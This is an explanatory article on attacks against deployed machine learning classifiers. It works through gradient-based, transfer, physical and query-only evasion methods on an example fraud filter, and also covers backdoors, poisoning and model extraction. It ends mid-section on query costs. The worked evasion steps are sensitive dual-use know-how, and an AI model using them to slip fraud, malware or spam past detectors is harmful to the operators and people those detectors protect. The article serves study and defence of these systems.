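# Attacks on deployed machine learning classifiers and the protections available to their operators

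## What a deployed classifier exposes to attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, photographed road signs into several dozen types, or card payments into fraudulent or genuine. In a machine learning classifier, a training procedure derives the sorting rule from examples that people have already labeled with the correct categories, so no programmer has to write it. A deployed classifier is one that labels new inputs inside a working product or service. Its operator is the organization that runs it and is responsible for its decisions, such as a bank, mail provider or car maker.

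Those decisions matter to people other than the operator. A fraudster wants one payment to pass, and a rival firm wants the model without paying to train it. Researchers call the study of attacks on machine learning systems adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary. It is a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and plans to revise every year.

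### From input to decision

Most models are functions with parameters, which are numbers that are set during training. In *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (SoK is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) write such a function as h_θ(x), where x is the input as a list of numbers, called features, and θ stands for the parameters.

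A payment filter with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a bank reduces each card payment to three numbers on comparable scales: x1 for how far the amount exceeds the customer's usual spending, x2 for how long the customer has held the account, and x3 for how far the delivery address lies from the customer's home. The filter then computes

z = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5x3 − 1

and converts z into a probability of fraud, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The parameters are 2, −1, 0.5 and the constant −1. The result z is the score, the classifier's confidence before any decision. The probability carries the same information on a scale from 0 to 1, since anyone who has p can recover z as ln(p/(1 − p)). A threshold turns the score into a label: the filter blocks the payment when z is above 0, which is the same as p above 0.5. For a payment with x = (1.0, 0.4, 0.4), the sum is 2.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 −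 1 = 0.8, the probability is 0.69, and the filter blocks it.

The operator can move the threshold without retraining the model. If the threshold were 1 (a probability of about 0.73) instead of 0, the same payment would still score 0.8 but would go through. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression. An image classifier may have millions of parameters and many intermediate steps, but it also takes in numbers, computes scores and uses a rule to pick a label.

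During training, a learning algorithm takes n examples x_i with known labels y_i and a loss function that measures how wrong each prediction is. It searches for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss, (1/n) Σ loss(h_θ(x_i), y_i). Developers then measure the model's accuracy on examples they held back. Once the model is deployed, its parameters stay fixed and it only computes h_θ(x) for new inputs x.

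Papernot and colleagues draw two points from this. The average loss on the training examples is a proxy for the expected loss on real inputs, so a classifier can have high accuracy and still make large errors on inputs that rarely occur. The 

procedure also assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that do. A filter that misclassifies one payment in a thousand works well for ordinary customers, but an attacker who finds a payment it gets wrong can send that payment repeatedly.

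The distinction between training and deployment is less clear when an operator keeps retraining a classifier on incoming data, since an input sent today may affect the classifier's parameters later. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter in this way. They classify this as poisoning, an attack on training, even though the filter was already in use.

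Ordinary software surrounds a deployed model, and an attacker can interfere at any step from collecting the input to acting on the output. Papernot and colleagues divide this path into four steps: the system collects raw input from sensors or stored data, processes it into features, runs the model, and passes the output to a person or another system that acts on it. In a self-driving car, these steps involve the camera image, the pixel values, the label "stop sign" and the braking. In the payment filter, they involve the payment message, the code that looks up the account and computes x1 to x3, the formula, and the instruction to block.

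Only one of those steps came out of training, so the maxim "the model is not the system" in the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* applies literally here. (OWASP is a non-profit foundation for software security, and the Exchange is its open guide to threats against AI systems.) However well the formula resists manipulation, somebody who can edit the customer database can raise x2 from 0.4 to 1.4, which lowers the example payment's score to −0.2 and lets it pass. The same guide warns that changing the threshold alone can invalidate earlier security tests.

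### What an attacker may want

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' objectives by the property the attack violates. The OWASP AI Exchange uses three verbs that closely match their categories: deceive, disrupt and disclose.

An integrity violation makes the system produce wrong answers that suit the attacker. The best-known method is evasion, in which the attacker changes an input so that the classifier mislabels it, but altering the model's parameters or the classifier's output has the same result. Some attackers want the classifier to accept what it should reject, and others want the reverse. For example, a fraudster wants a bad payment to pass, while someone with a grudge against a shop might want its honest customers blocked.

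An availability breakdown denies other users "timely and reliable access" to the service. Flooding a server does this to any software. Some models are also vulnerable because the amount of work they do depends on the input, so an attacker can look for inputs that take unusually large amounts of time or energy to process. *AESOP* (2026) studies such an attack on pipelines that chain several deep learning models. The attacker can only send slightly altered images and has no control over the weights, the training data, the scheduling or the machines. The payment filter would be a poor target for this attack, since it does the same three multiplications for every payment.

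The remaining category, privacy compromise, covers disclosure. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional security calls this "confidentiality". They use their term for the loss of information about both the model and the people in its training data. In model extraction, the attacker reconstructs the model from its outputs. Attacks on the training data include, for example, membership inference, in which the attacker finds out whether a given record was used in training. For a fraud filter, this might reveal that a named person once reported a stolen card. The OWASP AI Exchange also includes leaks of the inputs themselves, such as payment details on their way to the model.

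Attackers often pursue these objectives in sequence. Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step towards another attack. For example, a fraudster who has extracted the four parameters of the payment filter can work out offline which payments will pass.

### Knowledge and access

How much harm an attacker can do depends on what they know about the model and which parts of the system they can reach. Security researchers state both in advance as a threat model, because a defence that holds against one attacker may fail against a better informed one.

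Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. For evasion attacks, they use the term in a narrower and more common sense, also used here, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. That is enough to compute the payment filter's output for any input. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and see outputs, which may be scores or only labels. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters, or which features the model uses. One of the two attackers in *AESOP* is gray-box because they know how the pipeline fits together and can time each component, but don't have the parameters.

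Few operators publish their models, but Vassilev and colleagues justify studying white-box attackers as a worst-case test. Another reason is that secrecy tends not to last, since an attacker may extract the model, steal it, or train a similar one. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit still updates, notes that work on an offline copy is hard for the operator to detect.

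*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) argues that the label "black-box" merges what the attacker knows about the model with what the deployed interface returns. Many services return an explanation with each answer. One common form is the gradient, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each input. An attacker who receives gradients was not given the model's parameters, so "white-box" is the wrong term, but they have far more information than a list of labels. For the payment filter, the gradient of z is (2, −1, 0.5) at every input, and these numbers are the model's weights. A bank that offered its customers this explanation would reveal most of its model in the first reply.

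Even without explanations, a classifier exposes more when it returns a confidence score than when it returns only a label. A customer at the checkout sees only the label "declined". If an online service returns a score such as p = 0.69, the caller can see whether a small change in the payment moved it towards approval. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* therefore recommends rounding or hiding confidence values, though it notes that attackers can still approximate them by submitting similar inputs and watching for the label to change.

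An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. Two of them, control of training data and limits on control of its labels, concern training. A third, control of source code, means tampering with the learning algorithm or its libraries. The other three are control of the inputs at deployment (which they call testing data control), query access, and control of the model's parameters. An attacker can control an input without having query access. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls what a passing car's camera records, but does not learn what label the car assigns. *ATLAS* similarly distinguishes access to the physical environment from access to a model's query interface, and also counts indirect access through a product that uses a model internally.

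None of the six capabilities covers the answer after the model has computed it, which Papernot and colleagues did include among the points of attack. Set against the payment filter, the kinds of access look like this:

| What the attacker reaches | In the payment filter | Capability in Vassilev and colleagues | Attack surface in the OWASP AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The details of a payment | Testing data control | Model use |
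| Queries | Many payments, with the answer to each | Query access | Model use |
| The machine | The file or memory that holds 2, −1, 0.5 and −1 | Model control, if the attacker alters them | Break into deployed model |
| The output channel | The instruction "block" on its way to the payment system | None | Break into deployed model |

### Where ordinary intrusion begins

The two guides differ on the lower half of the table. Vassilev and colleagues say that AI systems are open both to adversarial machine learning and to attacks that resemble traditional ones, "including attacks against the platforms on which they are deployed", and they leave the latter to conventional security. The OWASP AI Exchange is written for people who have to protect a whole system, and it covers much of what NIST leaves out.

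The OWASP AI Exchange divides runtime threats by attack surface. "Model use" covers attacks that anyone could make by supplying input and reading output. "Break into deployed model" covers attacks that reach the live model by conventional means to change or steal its parameters. "All IT" covers threats that any software faces. The Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* excludes generic weaknesses such as SQL injection (inserting database commands into a form field) because other guides cover them. OWASP therefore includes platform attacks only where they reach assets specific to AI, such as the parameters, the inputs and the code that feeds the model or reads from it.

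Neither boundary is exact. Vassilev and colleagues exclude the platform, yet their account of model extraction includes side channels, in which an attacker infers a model from the electromagnetic emissions of the chip that runs it. The OWASP AI Exchange lists side channels under the direct theft of a live model. Other attacks use a model file but have nothing to do with classification. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) deals with files that exploit the loading software to compromise the victim's computer. Such a file could contain a flawless classifier, because the attack targets the computer rather than the classifier's predictions.

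Three cases show what the boundary is good for.

A payment filter can make mistakes without being attacked. For example, a customer buys an expensive refrigerator for her parents in another town, and the filter blocks the genuine payment, which has features (1.0, 0.4, 0.4). Vassilev and colleagues do not count this kind of inaccuracy as an attack, because nobody caused it on purpose. That seems right, but a deliberately provoked block with the same features would leave the same score of 0.8 in the log. The operator could tell the two apart only from context, such as a run of similar payments from one source. Accidental and provoked errors also need different remedies, since more representative training data may lower the rate of accidental errors while leaving plenty for an attacker to find.

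In the second case an attacker steals an administrator's password, logs in and replaces the model file with one whose constant is −3 instead of −1. The refrigerator payment now scores −1.2, a fraud probability of 0.23, and passes, as do many fraudulent payments. The break-in is ordinary intrusion, and *ATLAS* lists credential theft as a separate tactic from access to the model. But the classifier now gives wrong answers while the service appears to run normally. The NIST taxonomy does not fit this attack well, because its glossary defines poisoning as interference during training, and here training had already finished. The OWASP AI Exchange has an exact entry, "direct runtime model poisoning", and recommends mostly conventional protections: access control, encryption, and checksums that reveal a changed file. OWASP's treatment is more useful to an operator, because a security team that thinks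 only of intruders may reset the password and never check the model.

Those protections depend on the operator being honest. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) counts the service provider among the possible attackers, which might deploy a tampered model to its own clients. The provider would not need to break in to swap the file.

The third case is a crafted image. Someone puts a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier that would otherwise identify the sign correctly labels it a speed limit sign. Researchers have carried out this attack on physical signs, as Vassilev and colleagues recount. The attacker needs no account or password. The model file matches its checksum, the parameters are the ones the developers approved, and the code contains no bug to patch. Both guides cover this kind of attack. The OWASP AI Exchange contrasts such inputs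 with SQL injection, where conventional validation can reject the malicious text. A photograph of a stickered sign is a valid image of a real sign, so format checks will not reject it.

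## Evasion: inputs crafted to get the wrong label

The stickers on the stop sign are a case of evasion. Researchers call an input crafted to get the wrong label an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues date the first ones against spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two groups of researchers independently treated the search for adversarial examples as an optimization problem, in which one looks for the numbers that make some quantity as small or as large as possible.

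The problem has two common forms. Write x for the original input, δ for the change and C for the function that assigns labels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change that produces a label t of the attacker's choosing:

minimize D(x, x + δ), such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ is a valid input

Here D is a measure of distance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead fix a set S of changes that the attacker may make, and look for the most damaging one:

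maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

L is the loss function from training and y is the correct label. S limits the size of a change, and this limit is called the perturbation budget. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss small on given examples, whereas the attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the example to make the loss large.

An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The distinction doesn't matter for the payment filter, because it has only two labels.

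Most work measures the size of a change in one of three ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L0 distance is the number of input values changed.

### Natural errors, shifts and triggers

An attacker can send unaltered inputs and hope that the classifier mislabels one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this the "test set attack". In the formulas above, it is the case where δ = 0 already works. The paper therefore defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whatever it looks like. A fraudulent payment that the filter happens to miss is a natural error, but it is evasion if the fraudster chose its details because the filter would miss it.

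It is less clear how well the ordinary error rate measures exposure to evasion, and the paper's own authors disagree. Most of them argue that more errors should only make a classifier easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow replies that for security the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Both views can be right, because the error rate matters to an attacker who can only try inputs at random but not to one who can compute an error.

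Distribution shift is a change in the inputs that nobody aimed at the model. In December, for example, many customers spend more than usual, so x1 rises and the payment filter blocks more honest purchases. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this from evasion by whether the inputs depend on the defender's model. Any procedure, even a malicious one, that ignores the model produces inputs from some fixed distribution, so the operator can collect samples and retrain on them. An attacker who computes inputs from the model's parameters will send different inputs after retraining, because retraining changes those parameters.

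Backdoor triggers look like evasion from the outside. Vassilev and colleagues describe BadNets, a 2017 attack in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then assigned the attacker's label to any image with the patch. A backdoor attacker plants the weakness during training, whereas an evasion attacker exploits a model trained without tampering. Researchers have also found "universal" perturbations that make untampered models mislabel most images, so a pattern that works on nearly every image does not by itself prove tampering.

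### Whether the change must be imperceptible

Much of the research on images assumes that a person must not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face that restriction, and sorted attackers by what they have to preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example in Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| No visible difference from a given original | None that they found compelling |
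| The content of a given original | A pirated boxing match, cropped to avoid copyright detection |
| The appearance of a real input | A disguise that must pass both a face camera and guards |
| A payload | Spam that carries an advertisement, or working malware |
| Nothing | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

If the stolen phone relied on an ordinary camera image, a printed photo of the owner might be enough. Nobody would mistake the photo for a person, but the thief is alone with the phone. The formula for the smallest change hardly applies, since there is no original input for the photo to resemble. (The phone that Gilmer and colleagues discuss also measures depth, so a flat photo would be a poor choice.)

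Malware has a different restriction, because the program must still run and do its damage. Its author can rewrite most of the code, since usually no person reads it before the classifier processes it. In the boxing case, people do watch the result, but they want the attacker to succeed.

A less noticeable change can still help the attacker by providing deniability, and it may keep the attack working for longer, but a change doesn't have to be subtle to count as evasion. Small budgets are also useful in research, because a change too small to alter the true label lets researchers count errors automatically. But tests that use them measure only one kind of resistance. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet it produces a large distance in all three measures. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of handwritten digits, leaving each digit readable, a model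 trained to withstand small changes misread all of them.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss, which has one number for each input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use only the signs of these numbers. Their fast gradient sign method is a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

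Every input moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

Take the payment x = (1.0, 0.4, 0.4), which scores 0.8, and suppose it is fraudulent. The loss rises as the score falls, so each input should move against its weight in z = 2x1 − x2 + 0.5x3 − 1. That means x1 down, x2 up and x3 down. With ε = 0.23 the payment becomes (0.77, 0.63, 0.17), and

z = 1.54 − 0.63 + 0.085 − 1 = −0.005

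so the filter lets it pass. The fraudster has made a somewhat cheaper purchase, on an older account, with delivery closer to the customer's home.

No change much smaller than this could have worked. If each input may move by at most ε, then x1 can lower the score by at most 2ε, x2 by ε and x3 by 0.5ε, a total of 3.5ε. The score must fall by 0.8, so ε must be at least 0.8/3.5, or about 0.229. In general, the smallest L∞ change that brings a linear score to a threshold of zero is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The fast gradient sign method is therefore exact for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out.

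The smallest change to the same payment is different under the other distances. An attacker who wants to alter only one input can lower x1 to 0.6. The smallest L2 change is about 0.35 and moves each input in proportion to its weight, to roughly (0.695, 0.552, 0.324).

Dividing by the sum of the weights also explains why images are so vulnerable. If a linear filter has 1,000 inputs instead of three, with the same average weight and the same score of 0.8, the change needed per input falls from 0.229 to about 0.0007. A color image of 299 by 299 pixels has more than 268,000 inputs. Random noise of the same size does much less, because its effects mostly cancel out. Even in the payment filter, only one of the eight ways to move the three inputs up or down by 0.23 gets the payment through.

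Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.25, the error rate of a logistic regression model trained to tell threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An operator who sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would miss many of these errors.

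A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so one long step may miss the best direction. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest allowed point. Repeating the step gains nothing on the payment filter, because the direction of the gradient never changes. With α = 0.05 and a budget of 0.23, the first four steps lower the score to 0.625, 0.45, 0.275 and 0.1, and the fifth stops at the budget limit, where the score is again −0.005.

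For networks, the improvement is large enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls projected gradient descent the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. To find out how much a better search could add, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. It ended in many different places with very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better. The images were small, and they acknowledge that the experiment does not rule out rare points with a much higher loss.

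Carlini and Wagner return to the smallest change and replace the hard condition on the label with a penalty. For L2 distance, their attack solves

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Zᵢ is the score for label i before the model turns scores into probabilities. The function f is positive as long as some other label scores higher than t. The constant c sets how much weight f gets relative to the size of the change, and κ sets how far t's score must exceed the next highest score before f stops falling.

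For the payment filter with κ = 0, f is z or 0, whichever is larger. At c = 0.2 the best compromise is to change the inputs by (−0.2, +0.1, −0.05), which leaves the score at 0.275 and the payment blocked. Once c exceeds about 0.305, the penalty for failure outweighs the remaining change, and the search ends exactly at the threshold. For neural networks, too large a c makes the search move too quickly towards the target label and end with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. In one extreme case they made a large image classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

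### Transfer to a model the attacker cannot see

All of these calculations need the parameters, which most operators keep secret. An attacker can instead train a surrogate model for the same task, craft an adversarial example on it, and send that example to the target. This is a transfer attack. (Attackers can also search by querying the target directly, which is a different method.)

Suppose a fraudster has trained a surrogate for the payment filter and obtained

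z′ = 1.8x1 − 1.1x2 + 0.6x3 − 0.9

The surrogate's parameters are all wrong, but its weights have the right signs, so the fast gradient sign method picks the same direction as it would on the bank's filter. The surrogate gives the original payment a score of 0.7, and its absolute weights add up to 3.5, so the fraudster calculates that a change of 0.2 is enough. On the bank's filter that change leaves a score of 0.1, and the payment fails. A change of 0.25 is large enough to make up for the surrogate's inaccuracy. It lowers the surrogate's score to −0.175 and the bank's to −0.075, and the payment passes.

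The constant κ sets this kind of margin. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes Carlini and Wagner's finding that raising κ makes examples transfer more often. An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can use a large margin.

Adversarial examples are less effective when transferred between real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on each of two differently trained networks and tested them on the other. In the more successful direction, the transferred examples caused errors on 40.9% of digits, compared with 89.4% when the attack used the target's own gradient. Vassilev and colleagues list a real-world case in which researchers used a surrogate model to get past a commercial email protection system.

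Researchers still disagree about why it works. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave almost linearly, and that models trained for the same task, like the two payment filters, arrive at similar weights. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on networks made of many linear pieces. The explanation predicts that an input and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. In the tests they lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

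That verdict on approximate linearity seems too strong. Carlini and Wagner measured the target label's score along the line from an image to its adversarial version and found a correlation above 0.9 with a straight line. A path can cross many pieces and still be nearly straight. But near-linearity alone does not explain why two models should share a direction.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also reviews another explanation, based on the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not rely on and a small change can reverse. Two models trained on similar images would both learn these patterns, so reversing them would fool both. One advantage of this explanation is that it doesn't require strict linearity. Transfer also depends on the particular models. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that identifies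 the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main influences.

### From numbers back to real objects

The fraudster cannot enter (0.77, 0.63, 0.17) into the payment filter directly, but must make a payment from which the bank's software will compute those numbers. The second input, x2, is how long the customer has held the account, which the fraudster can change only by waiting or stealing an older account. If x2 stays at 0.4, the other two inputs must each fall by 0.8/2.5 = 0.32, to give (0.68, 0.4, 0.08). If the delivery address is fixed as well, x1 alone must fall by 0.4. These constraints reduce what the fraudster gets from each payment but do not prevent evasion.

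*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes in general terms the difficulty of turning an attack on a classifier's numerical inputs into a real object. Real objects such as programs or documents belong to the problem space, and a feature mapping φ turns each object into a list of numbers in the feature space. Reversing this mapping is easy for images, because the numbers are pixel values that the attacker can save as a picture. For programs, φ usually has no inverse. The attacker can compute a list of numbers that the classifier would accept, but there may be no working program that produces exactly that list.

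The attacker must therefore search among changes to the object itself. Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints on that search:

- The change has to be one that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code without removing any.
- The object must keep its function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker checks this with a set of tests.
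- It must look plausible if a person does inspect it.
- It must survive ordinary processing before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Even a permitted change rarely affects only the features the attacker intended. Code added to a program for one useful feature brings others with it, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Some of these move the classifier's score against the attacker, so the attack works only if the total effect is still large enough to change the label.

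Their experiment suggests that these constraints offer Android malware detectors little protection. They transplanted working pieces of code into malicious apps and tested the altered apps using a dataset of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The altered apps evaded DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and also a version hardened against evasion. Each took a few minutes to create on average. Earlier attacks on malware classifiers had kept the feature changes small, but there is little need for this limit when nobody sees the added code. Some of those attacks also failed to meet the other constraints. One, for example, only declared extra permissions in the app's manifest, and a defender could remove permissions that the app never used.

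Tables of records, such as payments or network connections, need similar care. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier that detects network intrusions from four features. Two of these, the protocol and the state of the connection, were categories, and each possible category had its own column, with a 1 if it applied and a 0 if not. HopSkipJump, an attack developed for images, changed the label of 81.8% of 1,000 records, but it wrote values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. The figure fell to 0.12% after the researchers discounted results according to how invalid and how distant the records were.

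After the records were repaired by rounding and keeping one category, the same attack changed 42.9% of labels. A2PM, a method that preserves the structure of such tables, changed 89.2% and took 0.17 seconds for the whole set, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

A test that ignores the constraints can therefore make a classifier look weaker or stronger than it is. The raw 81.8% includes records that could not exist. The discounted 0.12% makes the classifier look nearly immune, although a more suitable attack defeats it most of the time. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 100, the classifier's worst-case robustness was 73 against the unsuitable attacks and 13 against the suitable ones. These results cover a single model, and Silva and colleagues mainly checked the format of each column. They did not show that a real network connection could produce each altered record, which Pierazzi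 and colleagues would require.

### Glasses, road signs and commercial cars

A physical object has to fool the classifier from different distances and angles and in changing light. Researchers dealt with this by optimizing a pattern over many simulated views, a technique known as expectation over transformation. Besides the stickers on road signs, Vassilev and colleagues describe another early physical attack, in which printed eyeglass frames made a face recognition system miss the wearer or identify the wearer as someone else.

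The early road-sign studies attacked models that the researchers had chosen themselves. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's sign recognition. It did not establish how common such weaknesses were.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognized both kinds of sign and the others only one, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the classifier, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, and computed each attack's pattern on two surrogate models. This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model and car-sign pair. They drove towards each sign three times at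 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure in sunny weather.

Every attempt failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, and every attempt succeeded in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

The risk varied by car model, which the average does not show. Both successful attacks were against the stop sign recognition of the same model, and one used an attack whose original paper reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. An attacker with one of these cars to practice on can find out which pattern works, and the failures on other models do not protect its drivers.

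Wang and colleagues suspect that a form of memory accounts for many of the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could register it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

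If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability f, the chances are

hiding: fᵐ  appearing: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding works 3.1% of the time and appearing works 96.9% of the time. The formulas treat the moments as independent, but successive camera images look much alike, so the true difference between the two rates may be smaller.

Wang and colleagues also recalculated the success of the three attacks on stop signs under white-box access, using the models from the original papers:

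| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on commercial cars | White-box success, averaged over camera frames | White-box success, allowing for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory cannot fully explain the results, however, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns the researchers tried on it, and the car that failed had it. The low speed may also have made hiding the sign harder than it would be on a road, since a slower approach gives the car more chances to register the sign.

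The road tests covered only hiding, so they provide little evidence about false signs. In the calculations with memory, SIB's version for false signs succeeded 64.2% of the time when transferred to other research models, compared with 12.4% for its hiding version. On that evidence, false signs deserve at least as much attention as hiding in future road tests.

Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign has simpler options, such as putting a bag over it or knocking it down, which require no knowledge of machine learning. A bag also works throughout a car's approach and on every model of car. Signs go missing without attackers too, so a self-driving car has to handle an intersection safely even when its classifier detects no sign.

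## Finding evasive inputs by querying, and watching for it

An attacker with black-box access can search for evasive inputs on the target itself instead of relying on a surrogate model. The attacker sends an input, looks at the answer, changes the input and sends it again. Such a search can take thousands of queries, which the operator can watch for.

### Searching with scores

A service that returns scores lets the attacker measure the gradient. Suppose the payment filter returned its fraud probability with every decision. The payment (1.0, 0.4, 0.4) gets p = 0.690, which converts to a score of 0.8. A second payment, (1.1, 0.4, 0.4), gets p = 0.731, or a score of 1.0. The score rose by 0.2 when x1 rose by 0.1, so the weight of x1 is 2. With two more queries, the fraudster can find the other weights and then calculate the smallest change that gets a payment past the filter, as if the bank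 had published it.

Measuring one input at a time is impractical for an image with hundreds of thousands of them. An attack called NES (natural evolution strategies) changes all the pixels at random instead, and repeats this n times:

∇L ≈ (1/σn) Σ L(x + σuᵢ, y) uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per pixel value, and σ sets their size. Random changes that raise the loss get more weight in the sum than changes that lower it, so the total points roughly along the gradient. The attacker takes a step in that direction, as in projected gradient descent, and samples again. The Square attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss, without using a gradient.

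*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on undefended models using images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Successful attacks took an average of 14,324 queries with NES and 346 with Square. The NES attacks were harder because they had to produce one chosen label, whereas any wrong label counted as success for Square.

### Searching with labels alone

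A fraudster who can't see the scores learns only whether a payment passes. That result changes only at the decision boundary, where the score equals the threshold, so label-only attacks find the boundary and stay close to it.

Suppose the fraudster knows that the filter blocks the payment at x1 = 1.0 but passes a trivial purchase with x1 = 0. The fraudster halves the gap each time, trying 0.5 (passes), 0.75 (blocked), 0.625 (blocked) and 0.5625 (passes). After four queries, the fraudster knows that the boundary, which is actually at 0.6, lies between 0.5625 and 0.625.

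This finds the boundary in one direction only, and another direction may allow a smaller change. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2017, starts from an input that already gets a wrong label. It takes small random steps, and keeps a step if the label stays wrong and the input has moved closer to the original. HopSkipJump chooses its direction more carefully, by repeating three steps:

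- A binary search like the one above finds a point on the boundary.
- The attacker makes many small random changes to that point and averages them, counting a change as positive if it produces the wrong label and negative if it does not. The average points roughly straight across the boundary.
- The attacker moves the point in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and then searches back towards the original.

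For the payment filter, the average would point in roughly the direction that the gradient gives.

The original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes that fool a classifier. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) measured how many queries several attacks need to find an evasive input within a fixed distance of an ImageNet photograph. RayS, which needed the fewest, moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount and searches by flipping the direction for whole blocks of values at once.

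| Attack | Distance | Median queries | Queries that got the label the attacker wanted to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 74% |

The number of queries that attacks need is still falling. Most attacks begin in a random or arbitrary direction, but *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the first direction from the pattern of coarse and fine detail in the image, which takes no queries. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average L∞ distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 in this direction, compared with 0.363 for random Gaussian noise. With only 50 queries per image, the attack's success rate beat the previous best attack's by 32.5%.

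### What a blocked query costs

About half or more of the queries in the table got the label that the attacker was trying to escape. On a service that filters harmful content, these are the queries that the filter catches. A harmless photo costs the sender almost nothing, whereas a flagged one may lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose counting the two separately:

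cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

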